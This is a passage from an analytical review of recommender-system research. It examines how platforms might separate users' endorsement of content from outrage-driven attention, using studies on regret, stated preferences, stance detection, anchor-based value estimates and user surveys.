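Kim and colleagues found a gap between what people engaged with and what they said they wanted in 34 of 38 otherwise eligible people. They excluded the other four because they wanted to ask participants to explain the gap. The 34 out of 38 is a poor estimate of how many young people engage with news they would rather not see, because the test was easy to meet. A person had a gap if they engaged with a low-quality kind of post and gave that kind one coin or none. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each, so giving one coin is close to indifference.

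Participants next built a feed in an interview. People often give answers that make them look good, a tendency called social desirability bias. To reduce it, the researchers asked participants to curate news for an invented liberal activist, undecided 18-year-old or young conservative instead of for themselves. Participants named the values that should guide the feed, then ranked or discarded fifteen posts. For comparison, the researchers ordered the same posts by their original engagement on Facebook.

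The participants' feeds resembled this engagement ranking even less than random feeds did, and put more trustworthy sources near the top. Their political mix was about as balanced as the engagement ranking's. Four participants were exceptions. Two reasoned as a company would and tried to keep people on the site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable, so they chose attention-grabbing posts.

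The engagement ranking came from Facebook's users in general, so comparing it with the curated feeds doesn't measure how far anyone's curated feed departed from their own behaviour. The political balance may also be partly due to the researchers' choice of posts from across the spectrum and to the participants, 30% of whom were independents.

The persona task gives people less reason to flatter themselves, but it also changes the question by asking what somebody else ought to see. One participant disliked posts "trying to say you're wrong" but included them for a persona who might want to see both sides. People rating tweets from their own feeds one at a time, as in the Twitter audit, can't ask for balance, because balance is a property of the whole feed. Someone could reject every hostile tweet she saw from the other party and still want to hear from that party. The two findings are therefore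 compatible, but the Twitter audit is better evidence of what people would choose for themselves.

Research also finds little match between engagement and users' broader values. Epstein and colleagues found that X amplified values its users tended not to share. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that when people arranged a feed by their own values, its order was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking.

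### Regret after use

Someone can regret spending an hour on a feed without disapproving of anything they saw. Researchers have studied this kind of regret by asking people about particular sessions soon afterward.

*Reflect, not Regret* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2021) followed 29 Android users for a week and recorded which features of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and the messaging app KakaoTalk they used. To decide whether they regretted something, participants weighed what they had gained, such as information or contact with friends, against what they could have been doing instead. They regretted habitually checking accounts they followed, which soon stopped being rewarding. They also regretted drifting from a search into the recommended posts beside it, and watching "just a bit more" of a series of short videos.

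For *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) used an app to take a screenshot every five seconds on the phones of 17 people for a week. At the end of each day, participants looked back through their sessions and rated their regret from 1 to 7. The researchers used a language model to sort 34,313 screenshots from social media apps into activities, such as messaging or viewing recommended posts. Its labels matched those of human coders for 79% of the screenshots in a test.

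Participants most regretted opening an app with no particular goal. One participant regretted Facebook less when using it as "a nice break" than when using it to put off another task. On social media, recommended posts drew more regret than posts from followed accounts. Comment threads drew about as much regret as recommended posts, and people seldom regretted messaging.

The result for comment threads is suggestive because many arguments happen there. But Guo and colleagues asked only whether people regretted the session, and deliberately left "regret" undefined. Someone who spent half an hour reading an argument might have regretted what they read or how long they spent reading it.

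*Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these studies, collected reports on 1,445 social media sessions from 21 people, mostly undergraduates. The gap between how long they had meant to stay and how long they felt they had stayed predicted regret about twice as strongly as the session's duration did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). When the researchers put both in the same model, the coefficient for duration fell to 0.18. Regret was also higher at night and after people had been using a productivity app, when a session was more likely to displace sleep or work.

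However, participants described the gap after the session, so those who already regretted the time they spent may have remembered planning a shorter visit than they had actually planned.

Most of this regret is about lost time. It resembles the second phase of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which the user would like to leave but keeps going. Regretting the time is different from disapproving of the content. A man might approve of every cooking video he watched in an evening and still regret the two hours, while the woman who monitors the columnist may disapprove of what she reads without regretting the time. A platform that tried to reduce regret could shorten his session and keep showing her the columnist, which would suit them both. It would be a mistake to count his regret as evidence against cooking videos, or her lack of regret as evidence that she agrees with the columnist.

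These studies are too small to show how common regret is among social media users, and they weren't designed to measure how often people regret outrage clicks.

### Paying for everyone to leave

People can also keep using a platform they wish did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this with TikTok and Instagram in an experiment on more than 1,000 American college students (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2025; participant count from their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, 2026).

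The students first said how much they would have to be paid to give up a platform for four weeks. The researchers said they would later draw a payment at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied they would take it. This gave students a reason to be honest, since anyone who exaggerated their price could miss an offer they wanted. The researchers then varied who else would leave the platform.

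| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves and everyone else stays | Need to receive $55 | Need to receive $47 |
| Other participants on campus are asked to leave too, and some do | Need to receive $39 | Need to receive $37 |
| All participants on campus leave, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

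A normal measure of demand would pick up the first row, which makes both platforms look valuable. The last row has the opposite sign. Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who wished a platform didn't exist why they stayed on it. The most common answer was fear of missing out, which was the main reason for 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users. Only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without Maps, a comparison app with no social side.

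The number of students who feel trapped is less clear. In the payment question, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform, but only 33% said they would rather live in a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. The payment question concerned four weeks on a campus and the other a whole world, but the discrepancy shows how much the answer depends on the wording. College students are also unlikely to be typical, as Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge.

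The experiment complicates the usual contrast between what people do and what they say, because real money backed the students' answers. A student's daily use of Instagram shows what she prefers while her friends are on it, but not whether she would prefer that nobody used it, because the app never gives her that option. Similarly, a reader might open a columnist's work only because her colleagues will discuss it at lunch, and be glad if the whole office stopped reading him. But the experiment measured how much students valued entire platforms, and a student who would pay to get rid of Instagram may still like most of the posts she sees there.

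### Which preference should count

Many economists trust behaviour over words. Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* gives the usual examples of people who say they would pay more for healthy food but order the cheap burger, or who want a town centre with independent bookshops but buy their books online. He makes the same point about music by contrasting a pretentious description of his taste with the record of what he plays.

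Survey answers have other weaknesses. People forget what they saw, which is one reason to show them their own screenshots before asking about regret. Their answers can also change. A participant in Kim and colleagues' study remarked that people might feel liberal on some days and something else on others.

Critics of revealed preference reply that impulsive choices aren't a purer source of evidence about what people want. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) contrasts revealed preferences with "considered" ones, those people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Many people deplore the heated tone of online discussion and still engage with outrage. They may underestimate how much it harms them over time, lack a decent alternative, or give in to an impulse. *Recommended Selves* (2026) applies the economist Amartya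 Sen's older argument that one can't successfully infer preferences from actions. A person may watch one video instead of another only because it was eye-catching, and have no preference between the two kinds of video.

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read various news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to, then trained one model to predict each answer. They then recommended an article to each of 6,488 new participants. Some received the article that the first model ranked highest for them, some received the one that the second model ranked highest, and a control group received a random one. The main comparison covered 2,504 people for whom the two models ranked different articles highest.

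Of the participants who received an "actual" recommendation, 52% chose to read it, compared with 40% of those who received an "ideal" one. All participants then read the article, whether or not they had chosen it. On a seven-point scale, they rated the "actual" articles more enjoyable (4.02 against 3.52). But those who read the "ideal" articles felt better off (3.91 against 3.20) and were more inclined to say their time was well spent (4.26 against 3.87). They were also willing to pay about a fifth more for the service.

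In this experiment, the more people were drawn to an article, the more they liked reading it and the less they endorsed it. This casts doubt both on the assumption that people dislike what tempts them and on the use of clicks as a measure of welfare.

People can report what tempts them when asked. The "actual" preferences in the experiment came from a survey question, and the model trained on those answers got more clicks. Part of the gap between words and behaviour may therefore come from asking people about their ideals and then comparing the answers with their temptations. A defender of revealed preference could still object that "better off" is just another self-report, and that people who have finished an article on personal finance will naturally say it did them good. The click result weakens this objection, but the experiment can't fully answer it, because it involved a single article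 and asked people whether they would use the service again without observing whether they did.

Acting on those ideals can still be paternalistic, since it overrides what a person would choose in the moment. Edelman, who wants a richer source of information on values than revealed preference, takes seriously the worry about imposing "better values" from above. He suggests one possible reply is that people do have wise values, and that their revealed preferences don't settle what those values are. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) compares a recommender that helps people resist temptation to libertarian paternalism, the idea that institutions may steer people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. It stresses that such a system would impose no moral constraints beyond users' own preferences. This defence works if the platform has learned what a particular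 user wants for herself, but not if it has decided that angry content is bad for people in general.

Any feed, including one ranked by engagement, steers people because it has to put something first. It may also change what they want. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) warns that when a system keeps learning, it is hard to tell whether it has learned about its users, the users have changed, or it has taught them to behave in ways that serve its objective. This affects stated preferences as well, since after two years of angry columns a reader might sincerely approve of a habit that the feed helped create. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, reject the common justification that recommender systems are good for users because they satisfy preferences, and conclude that these systems lack a coherent normative foundation.

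The hate-reader who endorses her habit is the hardest test for both sides. Suppose the woman enjoys disagreeing with the columnist each morning and, after thinking about it, is happy to continue. Ranking by engagement gives her what she wants, but only by luck, since a reader with the same record who wanted to stop would get the same feed.

A survey could distinguish the two readers if both understood the question the same way and answered frankly. The willing reader might say she does not want posts like his because she thinks they are bad for the country. She might be embarrassed, as Skurnick was about her searches. She might answer "never" when asked how often she would ideally read him, yet have no wish to stop. Ranking posts by any of these answers would take away reading that she enjoys and approves of.

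Embarrassment, though, gives people a reason to deny wanting material they are supposed to despise, and much less reason to claim falsely that they want it. If a woman who writes hostile replies to a man's posts says "keep showing him to me", a platform can be fairly confident that she means it. If she says no, her answer is harder to interpret, because she might mean it or might be ashamed to say yes.

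Wrongly ignoring a "no" is also worse than wrongly acting on one. If a reader says "no" to a columnist without meaning it and the platform stops showing his columns, she can look him up in a few seconds. If she means it and the platform keeps showing them, she has to resist reading him every morning. That is a good reason to act on a "no" despite the doubt, as long as she can easily reverse it. Removing hostile columns from everyone's feed for their own good would be harder to justify, because it would override both what willing hate-readers do and what they say.

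## Separating endorsement from attention in behavioural data

The simplest way for a platform to stop rewarding outrage clicks is to change the weight it gives each action. In the earlier example, the columnist outranked a friend's holiday photograph in the woman's feed when a reply counted as much as five likes. With the same predictions, the photograph ranks first if a reply counts for less than about 1.8 likes.

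But a lower weight on replies also demotes posts that people answer out of kindness. Suppose a neighbour posts that her dog is missing, and the system predicts a 1% chance that the woman will like the post and a 20% chance that she will reply. It predicts the same for the column, so the two posts get the same score whatever the weights are, and changing the reply weight can't demote the column without demoting the neighbour's post too. X's extra weight on replies between people who follow each other would help the neighbour only if she and the woman follow each other.

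### Choosing weights by formula

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, worked out how a designer should set the weights. They define an action's value-faithfulness as how much more likely people are to take it on an item they value more than on one they value less. The best weight for users is proportional to:

**value-faithfulness / variance**

The variance measures how much the system's predictions of an action would change if it had trained on different data, and it tends to be high for rare actions. If a "love" reaction were twice as faithful as a like but its predictions had four times the variance, it should get half the weight of a like.

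In the earlier example, where endorsers replied to 2% of a columnist's posts and disapprovers to 6%, a reply has a faithfulness of 0.02 − 0.06 = −0.04, so the designer should treat not replying as a sign of endorsement. But calculating that figure requires knowing who endorses the posts, and the columnist's figure is wrong for the neighbour.

Milli, Pierson and Garg tested the formula on data on roughly 70 million links shared on Facebook. To measure value, they assumed that a "love" reaction showed full value and scored every other reaction by how closely it correlated with "love". They estimated the weights from one month of 2017 and used them to rank the next month's links. The resulting lists scored higher on this measure than lists ranked with Facebook's weights at the time. They also contained less misinformation and more links from better-quality websites.

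The misinformation result is more convincing because the researchers had not used misinformation to set the weights. The value result is partly circular because "love" helped define both the weights and the measure of success. The correlations could also overstate how faithful a signal an angry reaction is, because a link that many people see tends to collect more of every reaction. The data were totals for groups of users, so they can't show whether a particular person who pressed "angry" wanted fewer such links.

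The theory also covers writers who try to provoke engagement. Two competing writers end up making equal efforts, which cancel out, so the weights that are best for the user stay the same. Milli, Pierson and Garg note that this would not hold if the effort improved the content. Presumably it would also not hold if the effort made the content worse, as it does with rage bait.

### Reading what a reply says

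A platform could give friendly and hostile replies different weights if it could tell them apart. A language model could, for example, judge a reply's stance, meaning whether it agrees or disagrees with the post it answers. Stance is more useful here than tone, since a furious reply may come from someone who agrees with the post.

*MMDS-Bench* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 3,482 posts and replies from X. The models chose among seven labels, including agreement, disagreement, question and elaboration. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 79.9% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72.5%, GPT-5.1 71.6% and the weakest model 43%.

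Those figures partly reflect how common some labels were. Ding and colleagues also calculated an F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, averaged across labels so that rare ones counted as much as common ones. The best model scored only 42 out of 100. On a harder subset, the models usually interpreted the post and the reply correctly when taken separately, but more often got wrong how the reply answered the post.

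This was a hard test because every post and reply included an image, and 56% of the replies made their point indirectly, through sarcasm, memes or exaggeration. Two people labelling the same examples also often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Models do better on a narrower task. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about data centres, found that language models were nearly as consistent as human reviewers when they had labelling rules written for that subject. A platform would need such rules for every subject its users argue about.

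Sarcastic comments are particularly easy to misclassify because their literal meaning is the opposite of the intended one. If the woman writes "another triumph" under the column, a model that interprets the comment literally will classify her as an admirer. *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (2025) lists missed sarcasm as one of four main kinds of error, and gives an example in which a model classified a user's sarcastic attack on another user as support. *Sarc7* (2025) reports that language models generally classify sarcasm poorly.

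Sarcasm detectors both miss sarcasm and flag it where there is none. *Commander-GPT* (2025) describes one method that failed to detect the sarcasm in "the pa welcome center is hopping today", and another that tended to treat hashtags as a sign of sarcasm. Newer models may do better than those in these three studies, which date from 2025, but a reply that depends on a private joke can lack the information any reader would need to understand it.

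Even a fairly accurate model can be wrong about most of the replies it flags as hostile. Suppose it correctly labels 80% of hostile replies and 80% of friendly ones, and 10% of replies are hostile. Out of 1,000 replies, it flags 80 of the 100 hostile ones and 180 of the 900 friendly ones, so more than two thirds of the flagged replies are friendly. If half the replies are hostile, which is close to what Qi and colleagues found under rage bait, four fifths of the flagged replies are hostile. So a platform might do better to judge a post's replies as a group than to act on each one.

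Even perfect stance labels would not show whether someone who posts a hostile reply endorses seeing the column. Most readers write nothing, so they leave no text to label.

### "See less often" as an anchor

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) presents a method that uses one user action with a trusted meaning to interpret all the others. The paper tests the method on Twitter with data from millions of users.

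Each recommended post has a hidden value *V*, which is 1 if the user values the post and 0 if not. The platform can observe only what the user does, such as clicking, replying, retweeting or lingering. Milli, Belli and Hardt used Twitter's "See less often" option as their anchor, assuming that nobody presses it on a post they value, so P(V = 1 | press) = 0. They aimed to estimate the probability that V = 1 given everything the user did, and to rank posts by that probability instead of by a weighted sum of actions.

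The method makes three assumptions about the anchor:

1. Whatever else a person has done with a post, the chance of a press differs between posts the person values and posts they don't.
2. Pressing the button does not cause any of the other actions. This is plausible because a press is usually the last thing someone does with a post.
3. Once someone has pressed the button, the actions that led to the press add no information about value. A press means the same thing whether or not the person opened the post first.

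The calculation begins with all the posts that drew a given pattern of behaviour, such as a click followed by a reply. The platform counts how many of these also drew a press and how many didn't, then uses those counts to work out how many of the posts people valued and how many they didn't. The press rates for valued and unvalued posts relate the two counts to the two unknowns, giving two equations. Milli, Belli and Hardt put the press rates in a two-by-two matrix and invert it to solve the equations. The inverse exists because the first assumption rules out equal press rates, which would make it impossible to tell valued posts from unvalued ones.

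Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of unvalued posts draw a press and no valued ones do. Then, for any group of posts:

**press rate = 2% × share of posts that people do not value**

Suppose 2% of unvalued posts draw a button press and valued posts draw none. If 1.2% of the posts people reply to draw a press, then 60% of those posts are unvalued. If the rate among retweeted posts is 0.2%, then only 10% of them are unvalued. The method therefore works even though 98% of unvalued posts draw no press.

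The platform doesn't know the press rates for valued and unvalued posts in advance. Milli, Belli and Hardt estimated them by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued half of all notifications and, for the comparison, that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They call the approach a heuristic and warn that an algorithm trained to get clicks could produce more clicks without producing more value.

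They fitted the model to three days of data on notifications that Twitter's algorithm had selected, such as a message that several people had liked a tweet. The table shows some of the results.

| What the user did | Estimated probability that the user valued the post |
|---|---|
| Opted out of notifications | 0 |
| Clicked on the notification | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | 0.77 |
| Replied | 0.93 |
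| Pressed "favourite" | 0.95 |
| Retweeted | 0.96 |
| Quoted | 1.00 |

Retweets were stronger evidence of value than replies, and replies were much stronger evidence than clicks. Replies were almost as strong as favourites, which is surprising given how often people reply to things they dislike. Perhaps people replied more warmly to these notifications than they would to strangers' posts in a feed.

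The estimates also depended heavily on how Milli, Belli and Hardt assumed that actions influence one another. An early version of their model put the probability that a user valued a post they had clicked on at 0.32. This was below the starting assumption of 0.5, which implied that a click was a sign of dislike. The researchers found that people often clicked on a post to see what it was before pressing "See less often". Once they accounted for this, the estimate rose to 0.65.

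The method can also go wrong if hate-readers never press the button because they want to keep arguing. The model assumes that among people who clicked on or opened an unvalued post in the same way, those who reply are as likely to press as those who don't. Suppose people don't value 60% of the posts they reply to, but half of those who reply to such posts would never press. The press rate then falls from 1.2% to 0.6%, and the estimated share of replied-to posts that are unvalued falls from 60% to 30%. If none of them would press, the estimate falls to zero.

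Something like this may have happened with quotes. The equations produce an estimate of exactly 1 when nobody who quoted a post also pressed the button. Qi and colleagues found that most quotes of rage bait were negative, so it seems unlikely that people valued every post they quoted.

The method is right to conclude that the woman values the column if she leaves the button alone because she likes the quarrel and is content to continue. It is wrong if she can't stop, or if it never occurs to her to press a button while she is trying to drive the columnist off. Milli, Belli and Hardt point out that the choice of anchor helps determine what "value" means. With this button as the anchor, it means something close to "would not ask to see less of this".

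A positive anchor has problems too. Milli, Belli and Hardt considered using the favourite button as one, but noted that people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

### Inferring value from return visits

Another approach looks at when people come back rather than what they do during a visit. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the length of a visit can't distinguish interest from compulsion. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) suggest that the timing of later visits can separate the two, because useful content should keep bringing people back long after the pull of compulsive content has faded.

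In their model, each past visit raises the rate at which a person opens the app, and the increase has two parts:

**visit rate = base rate + sum over past visits of [m · f · e^(−f·t) + u · s · e^(−s·t)]**

Here *t* is the time since a past visit. That visit triggers, on average, *m* extra visits through the moreishness of its content and *u* through its usefulness. The moreishness effect fades at a fast rate *f*, and the usefulness effect fades at a slower rate *s*.

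Suppose m and u are both 0.3, f is 4, s is 1 and time is in days. Immediately after a visit, moreishness adds 1.2 visits a day to the rate and usefulness adds 0.3. A day later, moreishness adds only 0.02 but usefulness still adds 0.11. The platform can infer that a kind of content was moreish if visits with it lead only to a quick return, and useful if they raise the visit rate for days.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a platform can recover both effects if they fade at different rates, the content varies enough, and what people see doesn't depend on when they visited before. Real feeds are likely to break the last condition, since they change after each visit.

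The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose behaviour followed the model. Ranking by estimated usefulness gave these users the highest utility possible in the simulation, while ranking by engagement gave them much less when moreishness and usefulness conflicted. When the effects of moreishness and usefulness faded at the same rate, the method could not separate them.

It also needs a lot of data. One test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each, all from a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to make that many visits. Agarwal and colleagues suggest combining data from people who behave alike, but that would mix willing and unwilling hate-readers, whose behaviour can be identical.

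The approach should work for someone who spends Monday night in a furious comment thread and then avoids the app until Friday. The thread produced a long visit but no lasting increase in visits, so it gets little credit.

It works less well for the woman who has come back every morning for months to argue with the columnist. Her anger lasts overnight, so the column raises her chance of visiting the next day and the model counts it as useful. That is correct if she is monitoring him or enjoys the fight. If she comes back because she can't leave the argument alone, the model is counting a lasting grievance as a benefit. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour and that some users may keep returning even though their long-term goals are not being met.

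They cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention go together, and expect the method to be right about the direction of users' preferences on average. That is a reasonable hope for most users, but the method is most likely to be wrong about hate-readers. People may also return to a platform they would rather nobody used, as many students in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment did.

Optimising for return visits is also different from using them as evidence of value. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2023) describes a system that learns when to interrupt people. In its model, interest declines during heavy use and recovers during a break, so a well-timed break increases total interactions over the long run. Because the goal is still engagement, such a system might suggest that the woman take a weekend off so that she could keep arguing with the columnist for years without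 burning out.

### Modelling temptation

*Recommendation and Temptation* combines people's choices with their ratings. Each item has an enrichment *E*, which is what the person really wants from it, and a temptation *T*, which is its immediate pull. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it afterwards:

**choice score = c · E + (1 − c) · T**

**rating score = r · E + (1 − r) · T**

The central assumption is that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it (*r* > *c*). The table uses invented values for three items, with c = 0.25 and r = 0.75.

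| Item | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The column | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Local news | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| A documentary | 6 | 7 | 6.75 | 6.25 |

The woman chooses the column but rates it lowest. If the platform knew *c* and *r*, it could work backwards from the column's scores of 8 and 4 to an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 10. In practice, it has to estimate all of these numbers together.

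Recommending the most enriching item may not work, because she could do something else. Suppose the alternative is a gossip site with a choice score of 6 and an enrichment of 1. If the platform recommends only the local news, she goes to the gossip site. The documentary is a better recommendation because she would choose it over the gossip site, and it is far more enriching. But if the platform also shows her the column, she picks that and gets an enrichment of 2 instead of 6. An extra recommendation can therefore make someone worse off, which couldn't happen if people always chose what was best for them.

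In a similar true story from the paper, one of its authors ordered "Lawrence of Arabia" as their first Netflix DVD, returned it unwatched after four months, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

The researchers compared their method with four others by simulating 1,000 users and 250 items. Their method gave users the most enrichment in every scenario they reported, even when it had to estimate people's tastes from past choices and ratings. Ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings when the platform's items were more enriching than people's other options, because it kept people away from those less enriching options.

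A second test used real film ratings from the website MovieLens. The site had no record of what people chose from a list of recommendations, so the researchers reconstructed those choices from the dates of the ratings. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on ratings, and then used a model to simulate temptation and what users would watch as a result.

*Recommendation and Temptation* says that its results apply better to services such as YouTube and Netflix than to social feeds, where people consume a post almost as soon as they see it. It would also be hard to find ratings of posts that measure what the method needs. The woman might give the column one star because it is badly argued, although she enjoys reading it and plans to continue. The method would then treat that rating as her opinion of having read the column.

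### Finding what people were never offered

Engagement data can also miss things that people would value because the platform has never shown those things to them. Suppose it shows two posts per visit, and users open any given popular post 60% of the time. A system that ranks by average engagement will fill both places with popular posts and never show a gardening post that would delight 5% of users and bore the rest.

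The platform could instead replace one popular post with a gardening post on a user's first five visits. A user with no interest in gardening would open something on 60% of those visits rather than 84%. Over 100 visits, that user would open a post on about 1.2 fewer visits than the usual 84, a loss of 1.4%. The platform would find the gardeners and could show them gardening posts from then on. The percentage loss is smaller the longer the platform expects people to stay, because it needs to explore only at the start.

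This approach depends on people choosing what they value once they see it. If the platform showed the woman the columnist instead of the gardening post, she would open the column and the platform would identify it as her special interest. Exploration can reveal what she would choose from options she never had, but it can't show whether she chose out of temptation or anger. In the temptation model, trying out enraging posts also has a downside, because they may draw people away from something better.

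### Evidence other than engagement

Engagement may rise, fall or stay the same when one of these methods works, so it can't show whether the method has identified what people value. Milli, Belli and Hardt therefore did not report engagement figures for their anchor method. They used a handbook on educational and psychological testing, which lists five kinds of evidence that a measurement is valid. Such testing faces a similar problem because nobody can observe intelligence or depression directly.

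A method for separating endorsement from attention depends on whether the data can capture endorsement at all. Clicks alone can't, which is a reason for platforms to give users more ways to respond. The method also depends on whether people act for the reasons it assumes, which researchers can check by asking them. Researchers usually judge models that read stance by their agreement with human labellers, who are observers. Brady and colleagues found that observers saw more outrage in tweets than the people who wrote them reported, so a model could match its labellers perfectly and still be wrong about the writer.

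The third kind of evidence is whether a method's estimates fit together as expected, and it is the only kind that Milli, Belli and Hardt tested. They expected every action except opting out to raise the probability of value above 0.5, and their final model met this expectation. But they were assuming that a reply is a good sign, so a model that correctly found most replies to be hostile would have failed their test.

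Agarwal and colleagues tested whether their method recovers values they had built into simulated users. The temptation model's first test was similar. Such tests can show that a method fails even when its assumptions hold, but not whether real people return to useful content or rate things more thoughtfully than they choose them.

The fourth kind compares a measurement with something outside it. The fall in misinformation in the Facebook study is an example, though a person can value a false article or dislike a true one. Comparing the measurement with what users say in a survey that they value would be more direct. Milli, Belli and Hardt propose this but do not report doing so.

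The last kind is what happens when a platform uses the measurement. Milli, Belli and Hardt suggest that a platform should revise its measure if more users complain or leave. This check would catch a feed that had become useless or unpleasant, but it could also count against a feed that had freed the woman from her quarrel, if the quarrel was her main reason for opening the app.

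## Asking users what they want

A willing hate-reader and an unwilling one can leave identical records, so a platform that wants to tell them apart may have to ask. It can survey users, offer a button such as "not interested", or let users describe the feed they want. Few people respond to any of these, and the platform has to decide how far to trust the answers and whether to apply them to users who didn't respond.

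### From a few answers to everyone's feed

Companies keep most of their work on this private. A useful exception is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which came out of a day-long workshop with 18 people from seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute. Five of the seven platforms were already surveying users about individual posts.

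Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains how the company turns such a survey into a ranking signal for Reels, its short videos:

1. Each day, Facebook picks some viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. Engineers weight the answers to correct for who was asked and who replied.
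3. They convert the answers to two categories and train a small model to predict them. Its inputs include the predictions of engagement that the main ranking system already makes.
4. The model estimates how likely any user is to be satisfied with any video. Facebook gives videos with high estimates a modest boost and demotes those with low ones, while engagement still counts towards the ranking.

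The survey's ratings serve as labels, which reply data lack. If people who reply to a columnist's posts mostly rate those posts low, the model can learn to treat a reply to such a post as a negative signal.

Surveys can mislead a platform if unhappy readers are less likely to answer. Suppose 600 of 1,000 readers are glad to see a columnist and 400 are not. If 10% of the first group and 5% of the second answer a survey, the platform gets 60 favourable answers and 20 unfavourable ones, and concludes that 75% of readers are glad to see him. Weighting the answers can correct this if the unhappy readers differ in some way that the platform records, such as age, country or how often they visit. But hate-readers who are glad to see him may not differ in any of these ways from those who are not.

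The answers are also crude. Workshop participants said it was hard to get people to choose anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube once dealt with this by offering one unfavourable option, "not good", and four favourable ones that went up to "absolutely outstanding". Sorting the answers into two categories removes the difference between mild approval and delight.

Prediction is the weakest step. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. Predictions this weak can still help a system that chooses from thousands of posts. If it picked posts with predicted answers two standard deviations above average, the actual answers would be about 0.4 standard deviations above average. For any one person and post, though, the prediction would often be wrong.

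Meta reports better results, which are the company's own:

| Test on survey answers | Earlier rules | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision (share of predicted matches that were real) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of real matches that it found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Together, these figures imply that about 39% of the videos in the test matched people's interests. A system that always predicted "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rules. The new model is clearly better than guessing, but more than a third of the matches it predicts are still wrong.

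In a Meta trial with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The ratings are a slightly circular measure of success, since Meta had trained the model to predict them. The rise in engagement suggests that interest and engagement mostly coincide on Reels. They may coincide less often in a feed full of political arguments.

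Even an accurate model of this kind would have trouble telling whether the woman who reads the columnist is glad to see his column. Suppose 100 people have records like hers, and 40 of them would say they were glad to see it. A well-calibrated model would give each of the 100 a 40% probability of saying so. The survey has corrected the platform's average estimate for such readers, but the platform would still have to ask each of them to find out which 40 were glad.

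### Which question to ask

The wording of a survey determines what the answers measure. Workshop participants had often found that people's answers differed greatly depending on whether they were asked if they liked a post or if it was "good for the world". The woman might say that she likes reading the columnist but that he is bad for the world. Whether he stays in her feed would then depend on which answer is used to rank it.

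Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform could also try different survey questions until it found an innocuous one whose answers justified a more controversial demotion. They cite a claim, attributed to former Facebook employees, that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Users who answered it may have thought they were giving an opinion about one post.

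Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (*Retentive Relevance*, 2026) compared three survey questions put to users of a large video platform. All the researchers work at Meta, so this too is a company result. They collected about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each question across 18 countries, then tested whether the answers helped predict who would come back the next day.

| Question | Accuracy in predicting next-day return |
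|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 78.2% |
| How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | 83.0% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. Users answer it by predicting their own behavior, so an honest hate-reader who wishes she could stop would still answer "very likely". A campaigner who monitors the columnist might say that the columnist's videos match her interests "a great deal". The "worth your time" question comes closest to measuring endorsement, because the hate-reader could answer "not at all" while the campaigner answers "completely". A company that chose its survey question by how well it predicted the next day's visits would therefore have dropped the one most likely to distinguish these two readers.

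To use the answers in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict whether someone would say they were likely to return for similar posts. They left neutral answers out of the training data because including them made the model less accurate. If *p* is the predicted probability of a favourable answer, the ranking score changes as follows:

- Above 0.76, the video gets a fixed boost.
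- Below 0.38, it loses an amount proportional to 0.38 − p.
- In between, its score stays the same.

They set the upper threshold so that about 80% of boosted videos would get a favourable answer. For the lower threshold they targeted only 60% precision, so about two in five demotions would be mistakes.

In a 14-day trial, visits per user rose by 0.03%, presses on "not interested" fell by 2.6%, and reported content fell by 1.36%. These results are some evidence against the worry that asking about return visits fills feeds with compulsive or enraging material, at least on average and over two weeks. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that the trial doesn't establish whether people benefit over a longer period.

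### Why short tests can mislead

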